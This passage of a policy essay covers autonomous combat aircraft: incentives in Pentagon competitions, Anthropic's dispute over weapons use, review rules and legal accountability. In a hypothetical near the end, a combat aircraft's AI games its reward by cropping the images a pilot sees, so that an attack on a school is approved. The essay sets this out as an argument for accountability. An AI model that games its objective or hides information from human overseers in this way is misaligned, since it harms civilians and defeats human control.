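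Competition can also reward companies and countries for dropping constraints. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of the Pentagon's project to set up the new command wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow. Realistic competition is a better guide than a sales presentation, but Heron's agents learned their head-on attacks in a competition. If the Pentagon counts only kills and costs, it may favor aircraft that take similar risks.

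A supplier that keeps a constraint can lose its customer, as a dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes without a supplier's restrictions, and an elected government can reasonably want to set such limits itself. Other suppliers could still decide it is safer not to object.

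Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he also wants Congress to protect the human role in decisions about force. Pilots have strong reasons to reject an aircraft that might hit them, but they are less likely to notice if it never shows them the option to wait to strike a truck until it has left an apartment building.

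There is also disagreement about what should trigger a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the current definitions need an update. Under these definitions, two aircraft could use the same software to search, rank targets and choose a firing position, but only the one that attacks without a pilot approving each target would need senior review. If the rules were based on behavior, reviewers would examine these functions in both aircraft.

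Labels do have an advantage, because officials can apply them before an aircraft exists but learn how it behaves only after testing. The Pentagon could keep the current categories for the first review and add a second review, before fielding, for any armed aircraft whose software influences which targets the pilot sees, whatever its label. This would mean more work for reviewers but would cover the CCA's most important decisions other than firing.

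### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a CCA's software has learned to crop the pictures it shows the pilot because its objective rewards getting attacks approved. It crops out a school, the pilot approves the attack, and the missile kills children, a result nobody wanted.

The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software. The revised targeting instructions likewise make commanders responsible for following the law of war in their area. These rules at least prevent anyone from blaming the machine, but the pilot had only the cropped picture, and the commander may have had no reason to suspect it. Punishing the pilot would be like reprimanding the Patriot officer whose crew had done what the Army trained it to do.

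The people who chose the reward, or approved the aircraft without testing how it presents targets, had a better chance of preventing the attack. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles, its personnel remain responsible for developing AI as well as using it. But the directive doesn't name a person who must answer for the objective, and a court may find it hard to hold any of these people liable, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. American contractors also have some protection from lawsuits over defective military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. If officials had approved the reward in detail, the company might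 not be liable, because the aircraft worked as specified.

The United States would still be responsible under international law for what its armed forces did. That could lead to compensation for the families, but it wouldn't show which decision to correct. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked how the revised directive will prevent attacks on American troops and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, according to his office. It would also help to require a named official to sign the objective, along with a list of what it leaves out, before the aircraft is fielded. Investigators could then use the Senate's proposed records of targeting data and logic to compare what that official approved with what the software did.
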